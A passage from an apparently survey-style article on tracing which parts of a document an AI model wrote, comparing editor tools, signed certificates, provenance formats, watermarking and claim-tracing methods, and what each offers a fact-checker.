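Much of this guesswork arises because the software compares versions after the fact. An editor can instead save each change as it happens. *Dynamic history*, from the research lab Ink & Switch, describes the lab's prototype, which saves every character typed into a document and lets users look through the changes by author or time. The prototype builds on Automerge, a software library that keeps a document's full change history.

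With such a history, the editor can tell without an alignment that the author inserted "now". It also has a record of the author typing all 26 characters of the retyped sentence, so no stray letters inherit a label. However, if the editor stores a cut and paste as a deletion followed by an insertion, a moved passage looks new unless the software links the two events. Even a perfect record of the author typing "Visitors pay fifteen euros" doesn't link those words to the model's sentence about the price.

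Ink & Switch's *Fine-grained provenance* links parts of one file to parts of another, such as a passage in the source text of a scientific paper and the same passage in the finished PDF. In one prototype, a comment on the PDF also appears at the matching place in the source. These links don't show who wrote a passage, but if they are precise, they could carry marks from the source text to the PDF that a reviewer reads. Ink & Switch found that a rough match is enough for scrolling to the right place, but inaccurate links made more exact uses confusing, such as editing the source from the PDF.

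### Removing the mark or keeping the original

HaLLMark, the editor with a built-in chat panel, removes its highlight from text the writer rewrites and keeps it on the rest of the passage. The retyped museum sentence would have no stray marks, but nothing would show that a model had first supplied the claim. The writer can link the sentence back to the model by selecting it, choosing the original prompt from the history and labelling the text AI-written or AI-influenced.

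Hoque and colleagues designed HaLLMark for disclosure. The rule suits that purpose because a writer who replaces the machine's words with their own can fairly claim the new words. It is less suited to fact-checking because a reworded sentence can still be false.

Siddiqui, Nasseri and colleagues (2025), in *DraftMarks*, keep the original instead. DraftMarks shows readers how a writer and a model produced a text, using marks that look like masking tape, eraser crumbs and so on. Modern text editors store a document as a tree of nodes, in which paragraphs and headings contain pieces of text. DraftMarks attaches three things to each piece:

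- the author, either human or AI
- the prompt and its context, if an AI generated the text
- the complete text that the AI generated

After the author changes €12 to €15, the node still holds the model's original sentence. A reviewer who compares it with the edited sentence can see that the author changed the model's price, which would be a good reason to look up the correct one.

DraftMarks saves a new version only when AI text enters the document, when the writer removes a piece of AI text completely, or when the writer deletes ten or more characters from it. All other human revisions stay within the current version. Siddiqui and colleagues chose the ten-character threshold to capture small edits, but many changes of fact are smaller. Replacing a digit deletes one character, and changing "open" to "closed" deletes at most four. In such cases, the reviewer can compare the first and last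 wording but may not be able to see the steps in between.

Retyping the museum sentence would create a new version. Where the writer has removed a whole AI suggestion, DraftMarks can show a faint patch of "residual glue", and clicking the patch brings back the removed text. A reviewer could then see that "Entry costs €12" once stood next to the sentence about fifteen euros, which none of the character-based methods would show.

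Siddiqui and colleagues interviewed 21 teachers, academic reviewers and general readers, and adapted the provenance display to each group. Teachers wanted to see discarded suggestions, while academic reviewers thought that studying the writing process would take too much time. In an example where the writer later discarded AI text, only the teachers' view shows that text. The teachers' view would be better for someone looking for errors.

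DraftMarks can also mark text as AI-generated when it isn't. It marks any text that it cannot match to keystrokes, including anything pasted from another program, so it would mark a sentence copied from the museum's own website.

### Declared changes

A reviewer with a list of old versions must still work out which old sentence became which new one. The *lineage* of a word or passage is the chain linking it to its earlier wordings and to the requests that changed it. Xiao argues that saved versions alone cannot establish this chain. An agent may correct a word, or delete it and independently write a replacement, and the text before and after can be identical in both cases. Reactant, Xiao's add-on for AI agents, therefore requires the agent to declare what it did.

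Xiao illustrates this with a proofreading request. The old sentence reads "We recieved report from the the editor yesterday." and the new one "We received the report from the editor yesterday." The agent declares three changes, each with its exact position:

| Kind of change | Old text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Transformation | recieved (positions 3 to 11) | received (positions 3 to 11) |
| Addition | – | the (positions 12 to 16) |
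| Deletion | the (positions 28 to 32) | – |

When a proofreading request changes "recieved" to "received", Reactant attributes the whole new word to that request and links it to the old spelling. A Levenshtein alignment would instead pair most letters of the two spellings and treat only one or two as new. When a later request changes the word again, Reactant adds another link to the chain.

Reactant's check against the two saved versions catches an agent that leaves out a change or gives a wrong position, but it doesn't show whether the agent correctly described how the old and new text are related. Suppose an agent rewords "Entry costs €12" as "Visitors pay twelve euros". It can declare a transformation, or it can declare a deletion and an unrelated addition. Both declarations reproduce the new version, so both pass, but only the transformation keeps the link to the request that first introduced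 the price. The check also doesn't establish that the text is correct. An agent could wrongly change "yesterday" to "today", declare the change and pass.

A fact-checker can learn a good deal from a correct chain. Xiao demonstrates this with a sentence from the Reactant paper itself, which refers to "faster editing". Selecting the word "faster" leads to a request to omit the name of a cited paper and explain how the point agrees with earlier findings. Before that request, the passage described a particular tool and its popup interface. The request seems to be about presentation, but the resulting edit introduced the claim about speed, so a careful reviewer would check that claim against the cited paper. Earlier links show that one request added a citation and another replaced it with a citation of the original paper on the tool.

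The chain is weak wherever a change was not recorded, because nobody declared how the old and new wording correspond. This is true of 11 of the 25 versions between the first of these requests and the version Xiao examined.

All three edits to the museum sentence would be unrecorded changes in Reactant, because the author made them by hand:

| System | Author inserts "now" | Author changes 12 to 15 | Author retypes the sentence |
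|---|---|---|---|
| InkSync | Model's words stay marked | The 5 has no mark | A few stray characters stay marked |
| HaLLMark | Model's words stay marked | Changed part loses its mark | No mark, unless the author adds one |
| DraftMarks | No new version | No new version, but the original wording remains available | New version, and the removed sentence remains available |
| Reactant | Unrecorded change | Unrecorded change | Unrecorded change |

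Reactant works better than InkSync when a model rewords its own earlier text, because InkSync's link to the first edit breaks. DraftMarks gives the reviewer the most information about changes made by hand. Reactant and DraftMarks would combine well, since an editor could store the model's original wording and also require a declaration whenever an agent rewrites it.

### Finding lost links by similarity

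After a link has broken, the software may still have a copy of what the model wrote. It could compare every unmarked sentence with the accepted edits and suggest the closest match as a possible source. This needs a similarity measure that matches paraphrases but not sentences that merely share a topic.

Measures based on wording miss paraphrases. BLEU, the word-sequence measure that Hoque and colleagues tried and rejected for HaLLMark, would find no overlap between "Entry costs €12" and "Visitors pay fifteen euros". The researchers worried that wrong labels could damage writers' trust in the tool, but thought flagging possible cases for the writer to review might still be useful.

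Edit distance has the same weakness when it counts words instead of characters. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) measures how far AI has changed a document by dividing the word-level edit distance by the length of the longer version. By this measure, changing the price in "Entry now costs €12" scores 0.25, since one word in four is different. Retyping the sentence as "Visitors pay fifteen euros" scores 1, the same as replacing it with an unrelated sentence that shares none of its words.

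Other measures are meant to compare meaning. A language model can turn a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) tested one such measure and three others. They had 47 people read a short story by O. Henry and write two responses, one analytical and one creative, with an AI suggestion available for some of the responses. They then scored how similar every response was to the suggestion for that task. The scores from people who had never seen the suggestion show how much similarity comes just from answering the same question.

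| What the measure compares | Average without seeing the suggestion | Average after seeing it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.050 |
| Grammatical structure | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.029 |
| Meaning (embeddings) | 0.642 | 0.676 | 0.086 |
| Positive or negative tone | 0.040 | 0.092 | 0.004 |

All four averages rose, but the increase for meaning was not statistically significant. That increase was 0.034, which is small compared with the standard deviations among people, 0.104 without the suggestion and 0.082 with it. A threshold low enough to catch most people who had seen the suggestion would also catch most of those who hadn't.

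The effect was larger in the analytical task, where the AI supplied a complete answer rather than just an outline. In that task, the average score for shared words rose from 0.104 to 0.128, a difference of 0.9 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response written with the suggestion would score higher than one written without it about 74% of the time. The score is useful for studying groups of writers but is weak evidence about a single text.

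Welzel and Vincent compared whole responses about a shared story, whereas an audit would compare single sentences with particular edits. Wrong names, dates and prices should make this easier, because two people rarely invent the same error. But an author who looks up the correct price on the museum's website may write almost the same sentence as a model that happened to get it right, and no measure of similarity can distinguish the two cases.

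In a fact-check, a false match only leads the reviewer to do an unnecessary search. Software could therefore show similar sentences as suggestions, next to the model's original wording, and let the reviewer decide whether they make the same claim. None of these studies has tested how many lost links such a tool would recover, or how many irrelevant matches a reviewer would have to read for each recovered link.

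The author could also confirm a link while writing. Welzel and Vincent built an editor in which writers paste any AI output they consult, and a sidebar shows how closely the draft resembles it. Only four students tried it. One noticed the indicator jump after pasting in AI text, and another kept trying to bring the bars down. As with HaLLMark's percentage, a writer can lower the score by changing the words without changing the facts.

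## Keeping the record with the document and protecting it from change

A trace is useful only if the reviewer receives it with the version of the document it describes. Writing tools store the trace inside the document file, in a companion folder or on a server. This choice determines how much of the trace is left when the author exports the document, pastes part of it elsewhere or sends it to someone without the tool.

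### Three places to store a trace

A trace stored inside a file is copied with it. When the author exports the document to another format, the trace survives only if the exporting program writes it into the new file and the recipient's program can read it. Copying and pasting usually transfers the text and its formatting but little else. One writer who tested HaLLMark for Hoque and colleagues liked being able to copy the text with its coloured highlights and send it to someone. The recipient would see which words came from the model but not the prompts, which would stay in HaLLMark.

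Reactant keeps its records in a folder called ".reactant" inside the document's project, so the author can use any text editor and switch between AI agents. One researcher, who often switched agents partly because of usage limits, told Xiao that the history continued across the switches. A co-author who receives the whole project also receives the history, but a journal that receives only the finished PDF does not.

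Humanly stores its log on a server, and the reader opens it through a link. The reader doesn't need to install anything, but the link works only as long as someone runs the server. If the author pastes the text into an email without the link, the recipient can't find the log.

Hoque and colleagues suggest three ways to pass on a HaLLMark record: a link to the interactive document, a static report with the highlighted text and a list of prompts, or a structured data file that other programs can read. The static report is the easiest for a stranger to use, but it goes out of date with the next edit.

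The travel agent's colleague can avoid most of these problems by reviewing the email in the editor where the agent wrote it, before anyone sends it. A publisher or teacher usually sees the document later and in another program, so the trace has to accompany the document, and the reader may want to check that nobody has changed the trace in the meantime.

### Hashes in Reactant

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 digits and letters. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing €12 to €15 in a long report produces a completely different one. Reactant lists the project's files before each request and compares the agent's working copy with that list afterwards to find every file the agent changed, created or deleted. It stores the contents of the versions from before and after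 the request under their SHA-256 hashes and never overwrites them.

Anyone can recompute the hash of a stored version. If the result differs from the version's name, the contents have changed since Reactant stored them. Reactant also has a command that reports inconsistencies in the history, but it cannot reconstruct missing parts.

Xiao's system also records hashes of the other files that the agent used as context. Suppose the agent took a museum's entry price from a price list, and the price in the report is wrong. If the list's hash still matches the recorded one, the reviewer can check whether the error was already in the list or the model introduced it.

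Hashes are good at detecting accidental damage. They give less protection against someone who wants to rewrite the history, because computing a hash requires no secret. Someone with access to the folder could replace an old version, compute its new hash and update every reference to it, and all the hashes would match again. A reviewer could detect this only with a hash saved earlier somewhere that person couldn't change it.

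### Humanly's signed certificate

A digital signature adds the missing secret. The signer has two matching keys, a private key that nobody else knows and a public key that anyone may have. A program combines the private key with a message to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the two belong together. If someone changes the message, the check fails, and without the private key they cannot make a new signature that passes. Humanly uses a widely adopted signature method called Ed25519. Zhu and colleagues describe how it issues a certificate:

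1. The writer submits the task or requests a certificate, and Humanly freezes the session at that point.
2. Humanly calculates how much of the text the writer typed, pasted or produced with AI help, and runs whichever detectors the person who set the task had switched on.
3. It stores the results with the rules that applied during writing. The log and replay that readers see end at the same frozen point.
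4. It signs selected fields of the certificate with its private key.
5. A reader uses Humanly's public key to check whether anyone has changed those fields since.

Because the signature covers only selected fields, someone could change an unsigned field without invalidating the signature. A reader who relies on the replay, for example, should first check whether it is signed.

Readers also need to know who runs the Humanly server, because anyone can install one and whoever runs it controls the private key. A certificate from a university's server is therefore better evidence than one from the writer's own computer. Even so, Humanly offers more protection than most similar tools. Zhu and colleagues found no comparable signature in the public documentation of seven other products, including Turnitin's and Grammarly's.

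### What a valid signature establishes

Suppose the travel agent writes the email about the museum in Humanly and sends the colleague a certificate. Three different things could be wrong:

| Property | What could go wrong | Would the signature check reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity: nobody has altered the record | Someone lowers the stated share of AI text after Humanly issues the certificate | Yes, if the signature covers that field |
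| Completeness: the record contains everything that happened | The agent wrote the first draft in another program | No |
| Truth: the text is correct | The email gives an entry price, but the museum is free | No |

A valid signature establishes only integrity. Recorded typing, in particular, does not prove that a person composed the words.

Software can at least make some gaps visible. Reactant labels unrecorded changes. Humanly lists a switched-off detector as "not enabled", so readers can tell that the check never ran and don't assume it found nothing. It also marks a typing result as inconclusive when there is too little timing data.

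The record's completeness usually matters more than its integrity for finding errors, because a passage missing from the record may contain the wrong price. Integrity becomes important when people dispute who introduced an error.

### How people judged the certificate

In Zhu and colleagues' survey, verifiers, who inspected certificates, were more positive about Humanly than writers were (4.36 against 3.73 out of 5). The survey also included 30 owners, who set up a writing task. Verifiers gave the highest ratings of the three groups, including 4.34 for usability. Zhu and colleagues attribute the writers' lower score to a trade-off between having evidence they could share later and their unease about the recording.

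The verifiers saw fixed screenshots with some background information. The study did not test whether they could recognise an altered certificate or find a false statement in the text, so their ratings show only that the evidence seemed clear and fair to them. They also had less at stake than the writers, since nobody was recording them. The writers' score averages anxiety with accountability and proof of authorship, so it doesn't show how uneasy they were.

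### Privacy and control

A trace can reveal much more than the finished document, including abandoned sentences, pauses and questions to the model. If the travel agent mentioned the customer's limited mobility in a prompt, the trace contains health information that may appear nowhere in the email. Deleting text from the document doesn't necessarily remove it from the trace. In Reactant, a deleted confidential remark would remain in the stored earlier versions.

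Zhu and colleagues recommend telling writers what the software logs, who can inspect the logs, how long they stay on the server, and whether a public link shows a summary or the full replay. They also call for local rules on consent and appeals.

HaLLMark gives writers more control by letting them edit the interaction history, but some writers in Hoque and colleagues' study still hesitated to share it. One feared that readers would nitpick. Another was willing to share the highlighted text and the timeline but not the percentages, because readers might reduce the whole work to one number. The researchers also worry that publishers could use such a tool for surveillance.

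They also suggest protecting the edit history with a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries are very hard to change. This conflicts with letting writers edit the history. A compromise would let writers withhold entries but show readers where entries are missing. A tool made only for fact-checking could also record less. The reviewer needs the request, the model's wording and the later changes, but not the author's typing rhythm or when they left the page.

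### Formats that different programs can read

If the author and the reviewer use different software, both programs need to support the same format. One general-purpose format is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standardised in 2013. PROV describes things, the activities that produced them, and the people or programs responsible. A tool can treat a single passage as a "thing" and link it to the request that produced it. However, PROV doesn't define how to point to particular characters in a document, so tool makers would have to agree on that separately.

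The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has a more specific format, Content Credentials. Its basic unit is the *manifest*, a signed set of statements about a file, including a hash of the file's contents. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) explains how to use the format for AI-generated material. The main label shows whether a model created the whole file or contributed to it. When a person edits an AI-generated file, the editing program can create a new manifest that refers to the earlier file and labels the change as a human edit.

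These labels alone don't show which sentences the model wrote. C2PA also lets software mark the AI-modified parts of documents, images, audio and video as "regions of interest", and store the prompt. These details are optional, so they would help a reviewer only if the writing program recorded them.

Keeping a manifest with plain text is harder because plain text has no separate place for one. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* covers the three methods in version 2.4 of the C2PA standard. Encypher sells related services and wrote C2PA's text specification.

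| Method | Where the manifest is | When a copy loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | At the end of the text | When someone copies only an earlier passage |
| Comment block | In a comment or header of the file, directly or as a link | When someone copies only the text outside it |
| Web page | In the page's hidden header, directly or as a link | When someone copies only the visible text |

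The first method encodes each byte of the manifest as one of 256 invisible characters, so copying the complete text copies the manifest too. But if the author corrects even one digit, the text no longer matches the hash in the manifest. If the author combines two signed texts, the result contains two manifests, and Encypher's validator reports an error. The method therefore suits complete, unchanged texts better than passages in a document that someone is still editing.

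It also misuses the characters, which normally select a variant form of the character before them. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a discussion paper for the committee that maintains the Unicode character standard, Constable and Hadley (2026) argue that the scheme violates Unicode's rules, though they concede that it is unlikely to disrupt searching or the display of text. Software can avoid hidden characters by keeping the manifest in a separate repository, which C2PA also allows, but the reader then depends on an outside service again.

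Web pages could carry simpler labels. Weekly (2026) proposed an "ai-disclosure" attribute for any page element, such as a section or paragraph. Its four values are "none", "ai-assisted", "ai-generated" and "autonomous". Two related proposals label the whole page or the server's whole response. According to W3C's *AI Content Disclosure Community Group* (2026), Weekly also proposed a group to discuss how to label portions of pages, including whether a human had reviewed AI-written text. Such a label would help a reviewer decide where to begin, but it would record only what the publisher claims.

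The closest match to a provenance trace is Cursor's *Agent Trace* (January 2026), a draft designed for program code. It attributes ranges of lines in a file to a human, an AI, a mixture of the two or an unknown source. It can also name the model and link to the conversation that produced the lines. The same structure could describe a report saved as a text file.

The line numbers in an Agent Trace record refer to the version of the document in which the software made the record. To find the origin of a line in the current version, a program first runs a command such as Git blame, then looks up the trace for the revision that the command returns. This method has the same weaknesses as blame with moved text and with paragraphs stored on one line. An optional hash of each range can help find moved text, but only if the wording is unchanged. Agent Trace also leaves storage to each tool maker,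 so two programs that use the same format may still be unable to find each other's records.

| Format | Smallest unit it can label | Request behind the text | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROV | Anything the tool identifies, including a passage | Can be included | None of its own |
| C2PA | Region of a document | Optional | Yes |
| Proposed ai-disclosure attribute | Element of a web page | No | No |
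| Proposed page and server labels | Whole page or response | No | No |
| Agent Trace | Range of lines | Optional link to the conversation | No |

### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output, including text, so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Systems that only assist with standard editing are exempt from this requirement. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

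These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Code, published in June 2026, is voluntary. It does not prescribe a single marking technique, as Tech Policy Press' *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice Explained* notes.

The rules give a reviewer limited help. The provider has to mark the text its model generates, but Article 50 doesn't require the author to record which sentences remain in the finished document, who changed them or what the prompts were. The travel agent also doesn't have to label an email to one customer, because the agency isn't publishing it to inform the public.

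### When only the text survives

If the log is gone, the remaining evidence is in the text. Writing style is a weak guide to its origin, but a model can add a deliberate signal while it writes. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, developed such a method for texts by several AI agents. They call it implicit execution tracing, and it works in four steps:

1. Each agent has its own secret key. Before the agent chooses a token, the key and the preceding tokens determine a pattern that makes some tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less.
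2. Over a long passage, the agent therefore uses the favoured tokens a little more often than it otherwise would.
3. An auditor with a register of all the keys later scores how well each token fits each agent's pattern, and averages the scores over a sliding window.
4. The auditor looks for points where one agent's lead over the others changes, and assigns each stretch between them to the agent with the highest score.

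Let $s_a(i)$ be the score of the token at position $i$ under agent $a$'s key. For a window of $n$ tokens that begins at position $p$, the average is

$$S_a(p)=\frac{s_a(p)+s_a(p+1)+\dots+s_a(p+n-1)}{n}$$

A single token is almost no evidence of which agent wrote the text, since any agent might have chosen it. Over many tokens, the scores for the wrong keys average about zero, while the score for the right key stays positive.

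In texts written by four to six agents, the method attributed 82–87% of tokens to the correct agent. Two older watermarking methods, adapted to the same task, reached 74–84%. Two language models given only the plain text reached at most about 32%.

Nian and colleagues also tested whether the recovered origins help explain failures. They gave a language model transcripts of failed tasks and asked which agent was responsible. When the transcript included the agents' names, the model was correct in 35–54% of cases, depending on how it searched. Its accuracy was 0–4% without the names and 22–24% with origins recovered from the hidden signal. The signal therefore restored a useful part of the lost information, though the model was still wrong in most cases.

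Moderate rewriting weakened the signal only slightly. In a test where the auditor already knew the boundaries between agents, translating the text into French and back lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points, and doing the same with Chinese lowered it by just over five. Heavier rewriting weakens the signal more. Nian and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to remove or forge it.

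Single sentences are a greater problem for a fact-checker, because the method worked best with a window of 64 tokens, or roughly 50 English words, and a sentence such as "Entry costs €12" has only a handful. The method also assigns every stretch of text to a registered agent, so it would need an extra category for unmarked text if a person wrote part of the document. All the agents must have used their keys from the start, so the method can't attribute text from an outside chatbot without a registered key.

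## How a reviewer checks the marked passages

A reviewer who receives the trace with the document can find the model's passages in a moment, but checking whether they are true takes much longer. Software can point out which passages contain new facts and look for evidence, though a person still has to judge that evidence.

### InkSync's audit view

InkSync's "Audit Interface" button replaces the editor with a read-only view of the latest version. Traced text is yellow if the edit behind it added new information and grey if it didn't. The author's own text has no highlight. The reviewer then works through the highlighted passages:

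1. The reviewer points at a passage, and a menu appears. They can give a verdict at once or click "Verify".
2. If they click "Verify", a language model turns the new information in the passage into a list of search queries.
3. The reviewer clicks a query, which opens Google in a new browser tab, and reads the results. They can change the query or search further.
4. The reviewer returns to InkSync and marks the passage "Verified", "Incorrect" or "Not Sure". The highlight turns green, red or orange.

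A verdict on a passage doesn't change the text. It appears when someone switches back to the editor, where the author can correct the passage.

For the sentence about Iguazu Falls, the queries might be "Iguazu Falls swimming allowed" and "Iguazu Falls safety rules". InkSync doesn't suggest an answer. Laban and colleagues designed it on the assumption that a model may fail to detect that a statement is false but still detect that it is new.

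The queries can still influence the reviewer. A search for "best swimming spots Iguazu Falls" is based on the false claim and may return pages about nearby hotel pools. The 35 participants in InkSync's second user study rated the suggested queries 4.3 out of 5 for helpfulness and 3.8 for sufficiency, though the difference was not statistically significant. Some participants probably had to write their own queries.

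The "Not Sure" option is useful when a reviewer can't verify a claim. If a restaurant's website is down and no other page mentions the restaurant, a reviewer without this option would have to approve the recommendation or call it false, with no evidence for either.

### The new-information flag

The colours matter because a reviewer in a hurry will skip the grey text. The colours depend on the new-information flag, which the model sets when it proposes an edit. InkSync instructs the model to leave the flag at 0 for spelling corrections and for edits that only reword what the document already states. In one of the examples in the instructions, replacing "Elephants" with "Whales" counts as new information.

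To test the flag, Laban and colleagues randomly sampled 100 edits with the flag at 1 and 100 with the flag at 0 from the more than 12,000 that InkSync had suggested in the user studies. They shuffled the edits, hid the flags and labelled each edit by hand. The hand labels matched the flags for 195 of the 200 edits, or 97.5%. The other five were borderline cases, such as "Your dream vacation gastronomic adventure awaits!"

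This is a good result, but it doesn't show how much new information ends up in the unflagged grey text. If all five disagreements in the test were edits that the model had wrongly left unflagged, the error rate among unflagged edits would be 5%. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 edits to a long report, most of them grammar corrections, and flags 100. At that error rate, 45 of the 900 unflagged edits would add facts. A reviewer who checked only the yellow text would miss those 45 out of 145 edits with new information, nearly a third. This is a pessimistic reading of five borderline cases, but a test with equal numbers from each class can't rule it out.

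The definition itself is a bigger problem, because a rewording can change the meaning without adding a fact:

| Old wording | New wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| The museum is usually free on Sundays. | The museum is free on Sundays. | The exceptions are gone |
| Open daily except Monday | Open daily | Monday is now included |
| The drug was associated with fewer strokes. | The drug prevented strokes. | A correlation has become a cause |

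A model could reasonably treat all three edits as rephrasings and set the flag to 0. The test doesn't cover this problem, because it compared the model's labels with human labels for the same question, whether an edit adds information. For fact-checking, it would be safer to flag an edit whenever the new wording could be false while the old one is true. This rule would flag all three edits in the table, but not a correction of "too Paris" to "to Paris".

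InkSync's documents were also short, between 100 and 400 words. In a 50-page report, the model would have to search much more text to decide whether a fact is already there.

### How long the checks take

Laban and colleagues logged more than 500 verifications, some by authors during editing and some by reviewers during audits. InkSync generated one to six queries for each verification, 2.6 on average. Participants opened an average of 1.67 queries, and they opened at least one in 94% of verifications. A verification took 44 seconds on average from the click on "Verify" to the verdict, and participants finished 80% within a minute.

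At that speed, a report with 300 traced claims would take

$$300 \times 44\ \text{s} = 13{,}200\ \text{s} \approx 3.7\ \text{hours}$$

and the reviewer would open about 500 searches. The measured time leaves out reading the report, choosing the passages and correcting the mistakes. InkSync also counts edits, and one edit may contain several claims.

Claims in long technical documents will often take longer to check than those in the study's emails, which gave holiday tips. One of the false suggestions was that sushi was invented in New York, which a reviewer can check with a single page of search results. Suppose instead that a report states that a coating reduced corrosion by 30% at 80 °C. The reviewer may have to find the original paper, get past a paywall, locate the right table and make sure that it refers to the same coating. If such checks took five minutes on average, 300 of them would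 take 25 hours.

The study's time limit may also have made people hurry. Participants had five minutes to audit an email with at least five accepted edits, and at the average speed they could check six or seven. But a reviewer of a long report can save time by checking all the claims from one source together.

### Displays that show how the text came about

InkSync's audit view shows which edit a passage came from, but not what the author had asked for or which suggestions the author later threw away. DraftMarks, the tool with marks that look like traces of work on paper, shows both:

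| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Masking tape | The AI inserted new text |
| Crumpled tape | The writer deleted words from the AI's text |
| Torn tape | The writer inserted words into it |
| Smudge | The AI reworded existing text |
| Eraser crumbs | The writer's prompt, darker if the prompt was more complex |
| Residual glue | The writer removed an AI suggestion completely |
| Stencil marks | The AI gave feedback, which the writer followed (solid) or didn't (hollow) |

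Clicking the crumbs shows the prompt in faint letters, and clicking crumpled tape shows the AI's original wording for five seconds. A fact-checker can use the prompt, like HaLLMark's prompt cards, to decide what to look up.

The distinction between tape and smudges resembles the one between yellow and grey in InkSync, and has the same weakness. Siddiqui and colleagues use smudges for anything from a change of style to a sentence whose meaning has shifted over several revisions, so a reviewer shouldn't skip a passage just because it is marked with a smudge.

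In a test of DraftMarks, 70 people whose jobs involve writing, such as teachers, journalists and copywriters, read the same 600-word essay on social media and children. A writer had produced the essay with a lot of help from ChatGPT. Half of the readers, chosen at random, read it in DraftMarks. The other half saw the essay with the AI's sentences highlighted and the chat log beside it. On seven questions about the essay and how it was written, the DraftMarks readers averaged 4.29 correct answers and the others 2.86. The gap was largest on a question about where changes had occurred, which 51.4% of the DraftMarks readers answered correctly, against 2.9% of the others.

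The readers with highlights and a chat log felt almost as well informed as those with DraftMarks. When asked whether they had enough information to assess the writing process, they averaged 5.24 out of 7, compared with 5.74 for the DraftMarks readers. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that highlights and a log can create an illusion of understanding. This matters for audits because many tools offer this combination.

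Nobody in the DraftMarks experiment had to find a false statement. A reader can know that the writer rejected two AI drafts without knowing whether the third is correct. DraftMarks could help fact-checkers by revealing suspicious prompts or slow them down with details they don't need, and the experiment doesn't show which effect is larger.

In Reactant, a reader can select a word and go back through the requests that changed it. *IRIS* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general way to search a document's history. Its editor, also called IRIS, logs keystrokes and shades each passage according to how often the writer has revised it. The writer can point at a shaded sentence to see its earlier wordings, filter the history by a phrase such as "wording changes", or ask a question in plain language and get an answer that quotes the saved versions. Eleven writers used IRIS for one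 to three weeks and produced an average of 879 versions each, too many to read one by one.

Zhou and colleagues built IRIS to help writers understand their own habits, and asked participants not to use outside language models. Its shading would be a poor guide for fact-checking because it marks how much a sentence was revised. A reviewer who started with the darkest passages would tend to reread sentences the author had already corrected several times, and could miss a false sentence that was unshaded because the author had accepted it and never changed it. Asking IRIS questions would be more useful, for example "When did the price change, and what was it before?" The reviewer would still need to check the answers, because IRIS sometimes overinterpreted the history. One writer was described as having solved two problems at once, but remembered only needing a reason for a character to go to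 a party.

### Checking text against known sources

When the model worked from a known set of documents, software can compare its text with them. Quotations are the easiest case, because the software only needs to look for the same words. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, tested such a check with 26 creative professionals who were developing stories about climate change. An AI assistant answered their questions with quotations from 162 research documents. Each participant used two versions of the tool. One underlined each quotation in green for a close match with the source, yellow for a partial match or red for a weak one, and clicking the quotation opened the source at the right place. The other had only numbered links to the documents.

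The software marked 84 of 1,340 quotations yellow or red. The researchers checked all 84 by hand and found 79 wrong. The model had invented 37, attributed 36 to the wrong source and paraphrased 6. A reviewer can therefore rely on the warnings. The green underlines are less certain because the researchers didn't check those quotations by hand. The software also gives partial credit for overlapping words, so a long quotation that leaves out "not" could still be green.

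The coloured underlines drew attention to the quotations. Participants moved the mouse over a quotation or link 21.35 times on average with the underlines and 3.46 times without them. But nearly all of the 555 movements in the underlined version were over the underlines themselves, which the plain version didn't have. Only about 30 were over the numbered links, compared with about 90 in the plain version. Participants opened sources slightly more often with the underlines, 2.58 times instead of 1.77, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their trust in the AI rose from 4.58 to 5.11 out of 7. Xu and colleagues consider the underlines a promising way to prompt verification, though some people may have relied on the colour instead of checking the source.

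Most model text paraphrases its sources, so a reviewer can't check it by matching words alone. The text may also have gone through several models before it reached the author. Suppose the travel agency uses one model to summarise museum brochures, another to turn the summaries into an itinerary, and a third to write the email. If the email gives a wrong price, the mistake could have entered at any of these steps.

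Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, present a method that looks for the step. It needs a record of every intermediate text and of which texts went into which. In effect, this extends the provenance trace back to before the text entered the document. VeriTrail works backwards from the final text:

1. It splits the final text into separate factual claims, such as "Entry to the museum costs €12".
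2. It takes the texts that the model used directly for the final text and numbers their sentences. A language model picks the sentences that strongly imply that the claim is true or false.
3. A language model judges from this evidence whether the claim is "Fully Supported", "Not Fully Supported" or "Inconclusive". If there is no evidence, the verdict is "Not Fully Supported".
4. VeriTrail goes back one step and repeats the check. If the last verdict was "Fully Supported" or "Inconclusive", it follows only the texts that contained evidence. If the verdict was "Not Fully Supported", it goes back from all the texts it has just checked, in case it overlooked something.
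5. It stops when it has checked the original sources, when no texts are left to check, or when it has reached "Not Fully Supported" a set number of times in a row.

In the museum example, the price is €12 in both the itinerary and the summary, so the first two verdicts are "Fully Supported". Entry is free according to the brochure, so the last verdict is "Not Fully Supported". VeriTrail finds the last step at which the claim still had support, which is the summary, and marks it as the probable source of the mistake. The agency can then check other emails based on the same summary.

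The reviewer also receives the sentences that led to each verdict. VeriTrail discards any sentence number the model cites that doesn't exist, so the model can't invent this evidence, although it can still misjudge it.

Microsoft's blog post *VeriTrail* gives an example in which the final answer included the claim that problems with repairing electric car batteries contribute to weak car sales in China. The relevant sentence in one of the texts used to produce the answer stated only that such problems "may also contribute" to weak sales, and did not mention China. VeriTrail marked the claim as unsupported and located the mistake in the final answer. InkSync's flag could easily miss a change of this kind, since most of the words already appear in the earlier text.

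Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and on 560 claims from answers to questions about 1,479 news articles. Human annotators had determined which claims the sources supported. The table compares two settings of VeriTrail with a simpler method, which gives a model the 15 source passages most similar to the claim.

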